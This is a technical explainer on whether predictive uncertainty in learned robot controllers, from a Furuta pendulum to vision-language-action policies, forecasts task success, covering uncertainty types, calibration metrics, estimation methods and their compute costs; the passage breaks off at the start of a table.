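# Predictive uncertainty as a signal of whether a learned controller will succeed

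## What does it mean to read a learner's uncertainty as a forecast of success?

Predictive uncertainty is the spread of a machine-learning model's predictions for a single input. Robotics researchers compute it for controllers trained on data, and some read it as a forecast of success. They take a small spread to mean that the robot will probably succeed at its task, and a large spread to mean that it will probably fail. But the spread is a property of the model, and success also depends on the robot's body and surroundings, so the forecast needs supporting argument and evidence.

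A Furuta pendulum is a free-swinging pole on an arm that a motor turns. The controller has to swing the pole up and balance it. In *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks*, Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to do this from demonstrations and attached weights of different sizes to the pole. The network's input is a short window of recent states, actions and rewards. It doesn't include the pole's weight, which affects the input only through how the pole has responded. The same torque moves a heavier pole less, so torques that worked on a lighter pole may not bring it to the top.

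In Thakur and colleagues' method, the network outputs a torque and a standard deviation for that torque at every step. The method averages the standard deviation over recent steps and compares the average with a threshold based on the network's average uncertainty in the conditions where it has already trained. If the average exceeds the threshold, the controller stops and requests new demonstrations. Thakur and colleagues tested this stopping rule only in simulation. On the physical pendulum, they checked the rule's assumption that high uncertainty goes with poor performance, and found that it held.

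The pendulum network is a *learner*, a system whose behaviour comes from fitting data. It has learned a *policy*, a function that maps what the robot observes to an action. Other learners fit a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a planner uses the model to search for actions with good predicted results. Each variant of a task (here, each pole weight) is a *context*, and one attempt at the task is a *rollout*, or episode. The pendulum network learned by *imitation learning*, in which training adjusted it until its torques resembled the demonstrator's. In *reinforcement learning*, the system has no demonstrator to copy. It tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more.

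Success also needs a definition. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a policy has failed if the total reward of the rollout falls below a threshold. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a completed task and the threshold is also 1. This definition doesn't require identifying the moment when things went wrong.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares predicting a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but they can look up the word in a dictionary, while nothing can tell them in advance how the coin will land. Uncertainty that more information would remove is called *epistemic*, and uncertainty that comes from randomness is called *aleatoric*.

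On the pendulum, a pole much heavier than any in the demonstrations creates epistemic uncertainty, which demonstrations with that pole would reduce. The uncertainty is aleatoric if half the demonstrations start by swinging left and half by swinging right, and both work. The learner's predictions for the first move will then spread widely, and a thousand more such demonstrations would not narrow them. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, make the same distinction for vision-language-action policies, which are large pretrained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Their aleatoric examples are demonstrators who solve a task in several valid ways and physical contact with random results. Only the second should lower a forecast of success, because any of the valid ways will work but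 a grip that slips at random will make some rollouts fail.

Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what one holds fixed, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, since an extra input feature can resolve an ambiguity that more data of the old kind could not. If the pendulum network received only the current angle and speed, demonstrations with light and heavy poles would pair identical inputs with different torques, and the conflict would look like noise. With the window of recent history, the network can distinguish the poles.

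Researchers disagree even about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models that completely contradict each other. This learner has the maximum epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement between the remaining models, but almost none if it means the number of models that remain. Much robotics work uses the first definition in practice, because it trains several models on the same data, called an *ensemble*, and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty score.

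Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think the two-way split is too simple for the work people want from it, and they object to careless links between a model's uncertainty and its accuracy. They start instead from a decision and a loss, which is a number for how bad each mistake is. Uncertainty is then the loss that the model expects, under its own beliefs, from the choice that those beliefs favour. Suppose the choice is a torque, *z* is the torque the demonstrator would have applied, and the loss is the squared difference. The best choice is the mean of the model's beliefs about *z*, and the expected loss is their variance:

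E[(mean − *z*)²] = Var(*z*)

Nothing here guarantees that the learner's beliefs match reality. The loss also depends on the torque, not on the pole's final position. Anyone who reads this variance as a forecast of success needs separate reasons to think that the beliefs are accurate and that the loss is related to where the pole ends up.

### Three claims about one number

"The robot is uncertain here" can stand for any of these:

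- Uncertainty is high on inputs unlike the training data.
- Uncertainty is high where the model's predictions are wrong.
- Uncertainty is high where the task will fail.

People often run them together, and evidence for one regularly turns up in support of another.

A score can be designed to track unfamiliarity. Keller and colleagues built one that measures how well the policy's internal representations of the training demonstrations cover its representation of the current observation. The score is close to one when the current representation is far from all the training representations, and close to zero when it matches an isolated one. The calculation uses no actions or outcomes, so the score measures *training coverage*, meaning how well the training data represent the current situation. Keller and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily a harmful one. When they altered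 the inputs of a simulated robot arm, mild image noise raised the score for the wrist camera without any observed loss of success. One version of the score detected some alterations almost perfectly, including some that lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others that caused complete failure.

Knowing that an input is unfamiliar does not tell us whether the model's prediction is wrong. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) distinguish between a shift in the data and the range of inputs on which a particular model is competent. A model can do badly on a rare input even if the test data come from the same source as the training data, because the training set held few such cases. Classifiers also often give confident wrong answers on unfamiliar data, so uncertainty can stay low even when an input is both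 unfamiliar and misclassified. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two mistakes by an image classifier, which labelled one picture a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty and another a stone wall with 88%.

A task's outcome depends on the rest of the system as well as on the prediction. A controller that applies slightly too little torque can observe the result a moment later and correct for it, and a correct grasp can still slip. Sinha and colleagues therefore want engineers to judge competence by downstream results, such as how well a delivery drone lands, as well as by the accuracy of one component. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of large robot policies in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, where they find that a shift in the input alone does not reliably indicate impending failure.

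These claims need different tests. If an experimenter blacks out a camera and the uncertainty score jumps, that supports the claim that the score detects unfamiliar inputs. Supporting the claim that it predicts failure requires running the robot to the end of the task many times and recording the outcomes. Zollo and Zemel (2025) do this in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their confidence score is the probability that a policy assigns to the action it selects, and training ties that probability to the next action, not directly to the outcome of the episode. They give a reason to expect the score to track success (familiar states should bring both confident actions and successful episodes) and then measure whether it does.

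### Where the idea came from

Early work used uncertainty to decide when a machine should ask for help. In 1996, Clouse described a reinforcement learner that asked for advice when its estimates of the available actions were nearly equal. In 2007, Grollman and Jenkins applied a related idea to a robot that indicated to its teacher how certain it was about parts of a task.

Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, turned this into a general procedure. Their learner acts alone if its confidence in the chosen action is high enough, and otherwise pauses for a demonstration. They used separate tests for unfamiliar states and for ambiguous ones, where the teacher had chosen different actions in similar situations. A state counts as ambiguous if the classifier that picks the action has low confidence, and as unfamiliar if its distance to the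 nearest demonstrated state is more than three times the average distance within the training data. They needed the distance test because a classifier can be most confident far from any example. If the training points form a ring, for instance, many classifiers are most confident in its empty middle.

In Chernova and Veloso's experiment, the learner steered a simulated car at a fixed 60 miles per hour through slower traffic, and training ended once it stopped asking for help. The best version that relied only on confidence reached that point after 504 demonstrations, but it still spent 1.9% of the test drive in contact with other cars. The teacher had no collisions. Chernova and Veloso attribute such confident mistakes mostly to over-generalization. When they let the teacher step in to correct errors, the count rose to 703 demonstrations and the collisions disappeared. Confidence was therefore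 useful for choosing what to learn next, but a learner that had stopped asking for help could still drive unsafely. Chernova and Veloso did not present the confidence value as a probability that the drive would go well.

That ambition is closer to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an agenda for research on accidents in machine learning. Its section on changed conditions proposes that a model in a setting unlike its training should often perform well and should detect "when it is performing badly", with little or no labelled data from the new setting. The example given is a speech recognizer, trained on clean recordings, that transcribes noisy ones badly and with high confidence. The paper also suggests testing whether a technique for estimating how much a network's parameters would vary with a different sample of training data can estimate performance outside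 the training distribution. This is essentially the pendulum question, which the paper left open.

Thakur and colleagues cite the agenda for a slightly different idea. They describe predictive uncertainty as a "cheap proxy" for which demonstrations would be informative, and credit the proposal to Amodei and colleagues. The attribution is loose, because the cheap proxies in the agenda stand in for the reward. They appear in a section on supervising systems whose work is expensive to evaluate. For example, a cleaning robot might learn from visible dirt because a detailed human inspection costs too much.

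### What makes the signal cheap, and where the saving stops

In the pendulum experiment, the network that controls the pendulum also supplies the uncertainty. Other methods require extra computation, and the amount varies widely. To score 500 starting situations, Keller and colleagues needed 0.8 minutes of processor time with a method that uses one policy and 38.8 minutes with one that compares two, excluding the time to train the second policy.

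The larger saving is in data, because an uncertainty score needs no recorded failures. Training a detector on examples of failure requires someone to make a robot fail repeatedly, which Römer and colleagues describe as costly and potentially unsafe. An uncertainty score usually needs no reward at run time either, which helps because a robot working in someone's kitchen does not receive one. The pendulum controller is a partial exception. Its input window includes recent rewards, so it needs a reward signal while it runs, even though its uncertainty is not a function of how well the rollout is going.

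A learner's uncertainty is a score, not yet a probability of success. For example, a standard deviation of 0.3 in a torque does not mean a 30% chance of success or failure. To convert the score into a probability of success, someone has to compare past scores with past outcomes, including failures.

### Ranking and calibration

Uncertainty can therefore be judged by two standards. *Ranking* requires only that likely failures get higher uncertainty than likely successes. *Calibration* requires a stated probability of success that matches the observed rate, so 80% of the rollouts given an 80% chance of success should succeed. Zollo and Zemel write this as P(*Y* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*, where *C* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

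Three measures deal with ranking or come close to it:

- *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.
- *Pearson correlation* measures how close the relation between uncertainty and performance comes to a straight line, from −1 to 1. A useful uncertainty score gives a negative value, since more uncertainty should go with less success.
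- *Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It ignores the shape of the relation and registers only whether one quantity falls as the other rises.

Two others need stated probabilities:

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts rollouts into bins by stated confidence. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of rollouts in the bin. Zero is perfect.
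- The *Brier score* is the average of (*c* − *y*)² over all rollouts, where *c* is the stated probability and *y* the outcome. Lower is better. It rewards calibration, and it also rewards forecasts that depart from the overall average in the right direction.

Current work on robot policies tends to measure how well uncertainty ranks outcomes. *SentryVLA* (2026), for example, uses Spearman correlation and the area under the curve. Römer and colleagues correlate each task's average uncertainty with its success rate and call the result calibration, which can mislead. Keller and colleagues repeat the test and keep the name, but state that it measures correlation and not calibrated probabilities of failure.

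An invented example shows how much the two standards can differ. A pendulum controller makes ten attempts with different poles. Its uncertainty score happens to lie between 0 and 1, and an engineer treats one minus the score as the probability of success.

| Rollout | Uncertainty | Stated chance of success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 98% | success |
| 2 | 0.03 | 97% | success |
| 3 | 0.04 | 96% | success |
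| 4 | 0.05 | 95% | success |
| 5 | 0.06 | 94% | failure |
| 6 | 0.07 | 93% | failure |
| 7 | 0.08 | 92% | failure |
| 8 | 0.09 | 91% | failure |
| 9 | 0.10 | 90% | failure |
| 10 | 0.11 | 89% | failure |

Every failure has a higher score than every success. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a failure with a success, the score orders all 24 correctly, and the AUROC is 1. (The Spearman correlation is only −0.85. Outcomes take just two values, so most rollouts tie with one another, and even a perfect ordering cannot reach −1.)

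The numbers are very poor as probabilities. The average stated chance of success is 93.5%, but only four of the ten rollouts succeed. If the rollouts are split into two bins of five, the more confident bin averages 96% against a success rate of 80%, and the less confident bin averages 91% against a success rate of zero. These gaps of 0.16 and 0.91 give an ECE of 0.535. The Brier score is about 0.50, while forecasting 40% for every rollout would give a better score of 0.24.

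That constant forecast would also have an ECE of zero, since 40% of the attempts succeed, and an AUROC of 0.5, since it gives every attempt the same score. Good calibration alone therefore can't identify the rollouts that will fail. Good ranking isn't enough either, because it doesn't determine where to set the cut-off for stopping the controller. With the well-ranked scores, a rule that stops the controller when its predicted chance of success is below 50% would let all ten attempts through. A cut-off between 0.05 and 0.06 on the uncertainty score would separate successes from failures perfectly, but choosing it would require knowing the outcomes.

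Cao, Crandall and Goodrich report a milder case in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, using a real Sawyer robot arm that arranges coloured blocks on a table. Their forecasts come from checks on whether the robot's design assumptions still hold, rather than from the spread of a policy's predictions, but the same measures apply. The AUROC was 0.774 and the ECE was 24.4%. They then applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to observed outcomes, and the ECE fell to 1.8%. The AUROC stayed at 0.774 because a curve that only rises cannot change the order of the scores. Fitting the curve required a separate set of 2,405 samples from trials with known outcomes, which a raw uncertainty score does not need.

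## How is a learner's uncertainty computed, and what does it cost?

Many policies can fit the same demonstrations. They roughly agree in the situations the demonstrations contain but can differ anywhere else. Most methods for computing a controller's uncertainty therefore produce several such policies and measure how much their actions differ. Others use the range of actions a single policy might take, or how far the current situation is from the training data.

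Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the aim with a model trained on a sine curve between −π and π. For each input, the model outputs a mean and a standard deviation. Outside the training range, its predictions go wrong and the standard deviation grows. The standard deviation means little on its own, so Valdenegro-Toro compares it with the values inside the training range. The pendulum controller's stopping rule makes the same kind of comparison.

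The spread has an aleatoric and an epistemic part, which Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write as

Var(*a*) = E[Var(*a* | *θ*)] + Var(E[*a* | *θ*])

Here *a* is the action and *θ* the weights of one plausible policy. The first term, the aleatoric part, is the average variance within each policy. The second, the epistemic part, is the variance between the policies' mean actions. Suppose two pendulum policies have mean torques of 0.4 and 0.6, and each has a variance of 0.04 around its own mean. The aleatoric part is 0.04, the epistemic part is 0.01 and the total is 0.05. More demonstrations could remove the 0.01 but not the 0.04, and someone who sees only the total cannot separate the two.

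### Sampling the weights of one network

An ordinary network has one fixed number for each weight. In Bayes-by-Backprop, which *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced, each weight has a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. The network therefore has twice as many numbers to train and store. Thakur and colleagues' pendulum controller uses this method. Training minimizes

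−E[log *p*(*D* | *w*)] + KL(*q*(*w*) ‖ *p*(*w*))

where *D* is the set of demonstrations, *w* the weights, *q* the learned distribution over weights, and *p*(*w*) a starting distribution that the engineer chooses, called the prior. In the pendulum work, the prior for every weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical.

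The first term is large when networks drawn from *q* reproduce the demonstrations badly, and the second grows as *q* moves away from the prior. The first term narrows a weight's distribution when small changes to that weight would make the fit much worse, and the second keeps the distribution close to the wide prior when the demonstrations barely constrain the weight.

At run time, the controller repeats these steps:

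1. Draw *M* complete sets of weights from *q*.
2. Run the same window of recent history through each of the *M* networks, which gives *M* torques.
3. Apply the mean torque to the motor.
4. Use the standard deviation of the torques as the uncertainty.

For example, suppose five networks return torques of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 with a familiar pole, and 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 with a heavier one. The controller applies a torque of 1.0 in both cases, but the standard deviation rises from 0.06 to 0.42. For robots with several motors, Thakur and colleagues average the standard deviations across the action dimensions. To compare uncertainty with reward, they sum the uncertainty over every step of an episode.

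Each sampled network returns a single torque, so the score contains only differences between networks. It is epistemic by design.

*Monte Carlo dropout* uses fewer computing resources to sample networks, since it needs only one network of ordinary size. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too much on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but to estimate uncertainty they leave it on, run the same observation through the network many times, and take the standard deviation of the outputs. This score is also designed to measure epistemic uncertainty. The method works for dynamics models too. Deep-PILCO, which plans with a learned model, uses dropout to get a spread of predicted next states. The network must have been trained with dropout, and Lee and Har point out that this limits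 the method's use on large pretrained policies, some of which were trained without it.

Both methods assume that the sampled networks represent the full range of policies that fit the data. Keller and colleagues cite work in which the samples often converged to similar functions, and other work in which their spread correlated more strongly with noise in the data than with the amount of data. A score designed to measure epistemic uncertainty can therefore include aleatoric uncertainty.

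### Training several networks

A *deep ensemble* is a set of complete networks trained separately, with different random starting weights or with the data in a different order. Its members can disagree where the demonstrations do not determine the right action, and this disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. If each member also outputs its own spread, as in the example with torques of 0.4 and 0.6, the ensemble gives both parts of the uncertainty separately. Training time, storage and computation all grow with the number of members.

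Training several large robot policies from scratch would be too expensive, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained policy several times on the same data, shuffled differently each time. Most of their tests use only two fine-tuned copies. Because the copies start from the same pretrained policy, they may differ less than policies trained independently from scratch.

Measuring the disagreement is harder when each policy can produce several different actions for the same observation. A simple score, Action-L2, is the average distance between actions sampled from one policy and actions sampled from the other. If two identical policies each choose a torque of −1 or +1 with equal probability, a random pair of their actions is 0 apart half the time and 2 apart half the time, so the average distance is 1 even though the policies do not disagree. Action-L2 therefore mixes aleatoric uncertainty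 with epistemic uncertainty.

For another score, GU (for "generative uncertainty"), all the policies start from the same random numbers, so identical policies produce identical actions. GU is the sum of the logarithms of the variance of the policies' actions at each time step and in each action dimension. It comes closer to measuring only epistemic uncertainty. But it treats the actions as normally distributed, which Römer and colleagues consider a possible weakness when there are several distinct ways to do a task.

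### Velocity-field disagreement

Römer and colleagues designed their own score for policies that use *flow matching*. A flow-matching policy starts with random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form an action. At each step, a network takes the current numbers *x*, the observation *o* and the flow time *s*, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. It outputs a velocity, meaning the direction and speed of the next shift:

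*x*ₛ₊δ = *x*ₛ + δ · *v*ₛ(*x*ₛ, *o*)

With δ = 0.1, generating an action takes ten steps. An action is usually a chunk of many consecutive movements. SmolVLA, a relatively small vision-language-action policy with 550 million parameters, generates 50 movements at a time in simulation. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions, so the same policy can swing a pendulum left one time and right another.

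Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) is designed to measure epistemic uncertainty. It compares the velocities of two policies at the same point and flow time, for the same observation. If the policies are identical, the score is zero, however many valid actions they can produce.

The choice of velocities comes from a theorem about the KL divergence between the action distributions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of two flow-matching policies:

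KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*₂) = ∫₀¹ *s*/(1 − *s*) · E‖*u*₁(*x*ₛ) − *u*₂(*x*ₛ)‖² d*s*

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the exact velocities, and the average is over points *x*ₛ on the first policy's flow. The proof tracks the divergence over flow time. Both policies start from the same random noise, so the divergence is initially zero. It grows at a rate equal to the average product of the difference in velocity and the difference in the gradient of the log-density. For this kind of flow, that gradient is (*s* · *u*ₛ(*x*) − *x*)/(1 − *s*). The *x* terms cancel when the two policies' gradients are subtracted, leaving *s*/(1 − *s*) times the difference in velocity. The growth rate is therefore the average squared difference in velocity times *s*/(1 − *s*), and integrating it over the flow gives the theorem.

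A simple case confirms the formula. Suppose both policies have normally distributed torques with variance 1, and their means differ by 1. The velocities at flow time *s* then differ by (1 − *s*)/(1 − 2*s* + 2*s*²) at every point. The integral is 1/2, matching the standard formula for two normal distributions.

Epistemic uncertainty enters through a second step. One common definition is the average KL divergence from each plausible policy to the mixture of all of them. Römer and colleagues show that this quantity is at most the average divergence between pairs of policies. They replace each pairwise divergence with its velocity formula and the integral with a sum over the steps of the flow. For *M* policies and *N* steps, the score is

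VFD(*o*) = 1/(*M*(*M* − 1)*N*) · E Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₛ *s*/(1 − *s*) · ‖*v*ᵢ(*x*ₛ⁽ⁱ⁾, *o*) − *v*ⱼ(*x*ₛ⁽ⁱ⁾, *o*)‖²

where *x*ₛ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the point that policy *i* has reached at flow time *s*, and the average E is over random starting points.

With two policies, the calculation draws a batch of random starting points for each. At every step, it runs both networks at the first policy's current points, squares the difference between their velocities and multiplies the result by the weight. It does the same at the second policy's points, then moves each policy's points forward with that policy's own velocity. The score is the average of these weighted squares over both paths, all steps and the batch.

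The weight *s*/(1 − *s*) is 0 at the start, 1 halfway through and 9 at the last of the ten steps (*s* = 0.9). Disagreement therefore counts far more when the action is nearly finished than when it is still mostly noise. DECU, an older ensemble score that Römer and colleagues adapted to flow matching, also compares velocities, but only at one late flow time, 0.995.

The score only approximates the theorem's exact result, because trained networks estimate the velocities imperfectly and two fine-tuned copies are a very small sample of the policies that fit the data. The score also has no fixed upper limit or natural unit.

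### Perturbing a trained policy

Engineers can also avoid training a second policy by adding random noise to the weights of the first. Römer and colleagues scale the noise to the spread of the values in each block of weights. They draw the noise once, keep it fixed, and compute VFD between the original policy and the noisy copy.

Lee and Har change selected weight matrices by

Δ*W* = (*σ*/√*d*) · *AB*ᵀ

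where *A* and *B* are narrow matrices of random numbers, *d* is the number of inputs to the weight matrix, and *σ* sets the strength of the change. Narrow matrices save memory. For a weight matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a full set of changes takes about 4.2 million numbers. With *A* and *B* 64 columns wide, as in Lee and Har's experiments, it takes about 262,000.

The uncertainty score usually comes from comparing five versions of a policy, the original and four altered ones. If the policy needs random starting numbers, every version gets the same ones. The score is the variance of the actions across versions, averaged over the action chunk and the action dimensions. The robot executes only the original policy's actions. Each altered version keeps its changes for a whole episode. A moving average over five scores smooths out brief jumps.

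Lee and Har expect versions of the policy with slightly different weights to agree where the training data constrain its behaviour, and they treat disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. This argument is weaker than it is for Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns from the demonstrations how widely each weight can vary. In Lee and Har's method, the size of the random changes to a weight does not depend on how firmly the demonstrations fix it. Strictly, the score measures how sensitive the actions are to small changes in the weights.

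A *Laplace approximation* uses the training data to set the size of the changes to the weights. It fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, based on how quickly the training error rises as the weights change. Römer and colleagues could not do this for all of SmolVLA, so they restricted it to the last layer. It still took about five hours each time on one graphics processor (GPU), compared with 30 minutes to fine-tune a second policy.

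### The spread of a single policy's actions

Some policies already output probabilities. A token-based vision-language-action policy divides the range of each action dimension into discrete values, called tokens, and assigns a probability to each. The robot executes the most probable token in every dimension. For *D* dimensions, Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the selected tokens:

*c* = (1/*D*) · Σ max *p*

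A higher *c* means more confidence, so 1 − *c* can serve as an uncertainty score. The average can be high even when the probability in one dimension is low. If an arm has seven action dimensions, and the selected tokens have a probability of 0.9 in six and 0.2 in the seventh, the average is 0.8, the geometric mean is 0.73, and the minimum is 0.2. Zollo and Zemel compared several rules for combining the probabilities and used the plain average in their main experiments.

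Token probabilities mostly reflect aleatoric uncertainty. The value of *c* falls when a policy has learned two equally good ways to start a task, or when two neighbouring tokens for almost the same movement split the probability. Unfamiliar scenes may also lower the probabilities, but a single network contains no information about how other networks would have fitted the same data. Keller and colleagues therefore consider any link between such scores and training coverage indirect.

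Zollo and Zemel reduce the effect of wording on *c* by having a language model rephrase the instruction. They compute *c* for each version and average the results, while the robot follows the original instruction. All the values come from the same weights, so averaging over phrasings does not make *c* an epistemic score.

Flow-matching policies do not output token probabilities, but they can generate many actions for one observation. ACE (action-chunk entropy) counts the sampled positions in each cell of a grid and computes the entropy of that distribution, which is high when the samples are spread evenly over many cells. In Römer and colleagues' version, each side of a cell is 3% of the samples' range in that direction, so doubling all the distances between samples would not change the entropy. Lee and Har also test a plain sampling score, which uses the same variance formula as their perturbation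 method but varies the starting noise instead of the weights. Both scores mainly measure aleatoric uncertainty.

Other single-policy scores do not measure the spread of actions at one moment:

- STAC compares the actions that a policy planned at its last decision with those it plans now for the same future moments. It detects changes of plan, which can have either kind of cause.
- Token entropy measures how widely the policy's language component spreads its probability over possible next tokens in the input. It is mainly aleatoric.
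- Perplexity measures how improbable the wording of the instruction is to the same component, and is also mainly aleatoric. Neither of these language scores requires the policy to generate an action.

### Distance from the training data

A *Gaussian process* has no network weights to sample. It places a probability distribution directly on functions from situations to actions. Its main assumption is that similar inputs have similar outputs, with a function called a kernel to define similarity. A common choice is

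*k*(*z*, *z*′) = exp(−‖*z* − *z*′‖² / 2*ℓ*²)

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth *ℓ* sets how quickly it falls. Given training inputs *Z*, the variance at a new input *z* is

*u*(*z*) = *k*(*z*, *z*) − *k*(*z*, *Z*)(*K* + *λI*)⁻¹*k*(*Z*, *z*)

The first term is the variance before any data, which equals 1 for this kernel. The second is how much the training data reduce that variance. It contains the similarities between *z* and the training inputs, and the matrix *K* of similarities among the training inputs. The small number *λ* allows for noise, and *I* is the identity matrix.

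With a single training point, the formula reduces to 1 − *k*²/(1 + *λ*). The table gives some values for *λ* = 0.001.

| Training data | *u*(*z*) |
|---|---|
| One point, identical to *z* | 0.001 |
| One point with similarity 0.5 to *z* | 0.750 |
| The same point twice | 0.750 |
| Two points on opposite sides of *z*, each with similarity 0.5 | 0.530 |
| Only points far from *z* | 1.000 |

Recording the same situation twice hardly changes the variance, because *K* accounts for the duplication. Adding a point on the other side of *z* lowers the variance considerably.

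The variance formula doesn't use the demonstrated actions, so if two teachers chose opposite torques in the same situation, the variance would still be about 0.001. For a given kernel, the score therefore measures only epistemic uncertainty. The actions affect the score indirectly in Thakur and colleagues' version, which chooses the kernel's settings to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible.

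Thakur and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with Bayes-by-Backprop on a simple simulated task in which a controller must stop a sliding mass. The Gaussian process performed worse when a longer history window increased the input from 6 numbers to 18. It also failed on simulated walking and swimming robots, which have even larger inputs. Its predictions also took more computation.

Keller and colleagues' coverage score comes from kernel-variance heads, which avoid raw inputs such as camera pixels. They apply the same formula to a policy's internal representations, which are lists of numbers that the network computes on the way to an action. Setting up a head takes four steps:

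1. Run the trained policy on observations from its training demonstrations and store the representations.
2. Rescale the representations so that directions with large natural variation do not dominate the distances. One of the heads first compresses them.
3. Compute the similarities between all pairs, which gives *K*.
4. Factorize *K* + *λI* once, so that later scores need only a quick calculation.

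The policy doesn't change. To score a new observation, the head takes the policy's representation of that observation, rescales it in the same way and evaluates *u*(*z*). When new demonstrations arrive, Keller and colleagues refit the head, and the score falls at the added observations.

They test two main heads on SmolVLA. KV-CTX uses representations from the part of the network that processes the images and the instruction. It averages them separately for each of two cameras and for the instruction, appends eight numbers for the robot's position, and compresses the resulting 2,888 numbers to 512. KV-DEC uses representations from the part that generates actions, taken at the ninth of ten flow steps from a fixed random start. It uses 480 numbers, and its larger *λ* of 0.01 makes its score at an isolated training point about 0.01. Smaller heads of the same type each use only one camera, the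 instruction or the robot's position, which can help identify which input is unfamiliar.

Such a head measures coverage of the policy's representations, so it cannot distinguish two different scenes if the network gives them nearly the same representation.

Three other scores measure distance from the training data without a Gaussian process. PCA-KMeans groups the representations from successful rollouts into clusters and measures the distance from the current representation to the nearest cluster centre. Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The copy is accurate on familiar inputs, so a large copying error suggests an unfamiliar one. logpZO fits a flow that turns noise into training representations, then runs it backwards from the current representation. Unfamiliar representations end up far from the centre of the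 noise distribution. All three scores respond to a lack of relevant data, which is a source of epistemic uncertainty, but they do not estimate how much the plausible policies differ.

### What the calculations cost

Römer and colleagues measured how much time uncertainty scores add to their real robot's policy, which needs 170 milliseconds to generate one chunk of actions. To save time, they computed VFD only along the path of the policy that controls the robot, and at no more than four flow times.

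| Second opinion | Flow times compared | Action samples | Added time | Total relative to the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three other policies (ensemble of four) | 4 | 8 | 251 ms | 2.48× |
| One other policy (ensemble of two) | 4 | 8 | 89 ms | 1.53× |
| One other policy | 1 | 8 | 49 ms | 1.29× |
| One other policy | 1 | 1 | 32 ms | 1.19× |
| A noisy copy of the same policy | 1 | 1 | 29 ms | 1.17× |

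Using a noisy copy avoids training a second policy but saves almost no time at run time, because the copy still has to process the images and the instruction again. The versions that needed less computation were somewhat less accurate at detecting failures. In these tests, the robot carried out 15 actions a second in chunks of 15, so it needed a new chunk about once a second. Even the ensemble of four takes less than half of that time, at 421 milliseconds in total.

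Keller and colleagues compared computing time in a different setting, where SmolVLA learns in rounds and the uncertainty score selects the next demonstrations. The middle column gives the added GPU time per round, including further training of the second policy for scores that use one. The last column gives the time to score 500 starting situations after training.

| Score | Policies | Added GPU-minutes per round | GPU-minutes for 500 situations |
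|---|---|---|---|
| KV-CTX | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| KV-DEC | 1 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| GU | 2 | 44.6 | 13.8 |
| VFD | 2 | 43.8 | 38.8 |

KV-CTX takes the least compute because it uses representations that the policy computes anyway. KV-DEC has to repeat nine steps of action generation. Most of VFD's compute time per round is the 34.8 minutes spent training the second policy, which also needs about four GPU-hours of initial training. Over 15 rounds, the totals are about 15 GPU-minutes for KV-CTX and 15 GPU-hours for VFD.

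In these tests, VFD took almost five seconds per situation, compared with 89 milliseconds in the first table. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Keller and colleagues timed complete jobs that follow the paths of both policies, on older GPUs, while Römer and colleagues timed only the extra work for each chunk in a reduced version.

The computation a kernel head needs depends mainly on the number of stored observations. With about 1,500, the factorization takes well under a second. Scoring situations in the middle of a task requires observations from throughout the demonstrations, and Keller and colleagues kept every tenth frame, or about 10,000. A GPU can still handle that many, but computation time grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as many would take about a thousand times as long. The computation needed to run an ensemble does not depend on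 the amount of training data, but it rises with the size of the policy.

Weight perturbation requires someone to choose the strength of the noise, *σ*. Lee and Har describe their method as training-free, but the best value of *σ* was 0.6 for one policy in simulation, 0.05 for another, and 0.1 for the first policy after further training on a real robot. They chose the last value by comparing scores on 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts, so the method did need recorded failures on the real robot.

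## Why should uncertainty about an action forecast the outcome of a task?

An uncertainty score describes a single prediction, such as a torque or a next state, but success depends on the whole rollout. Using the score to forecast success means reasoning in several steps from sparse training data to a failed task, and each step needs its own assumption.

| Link | Assumption | How it can break on the pendulum |
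|---|---|---|
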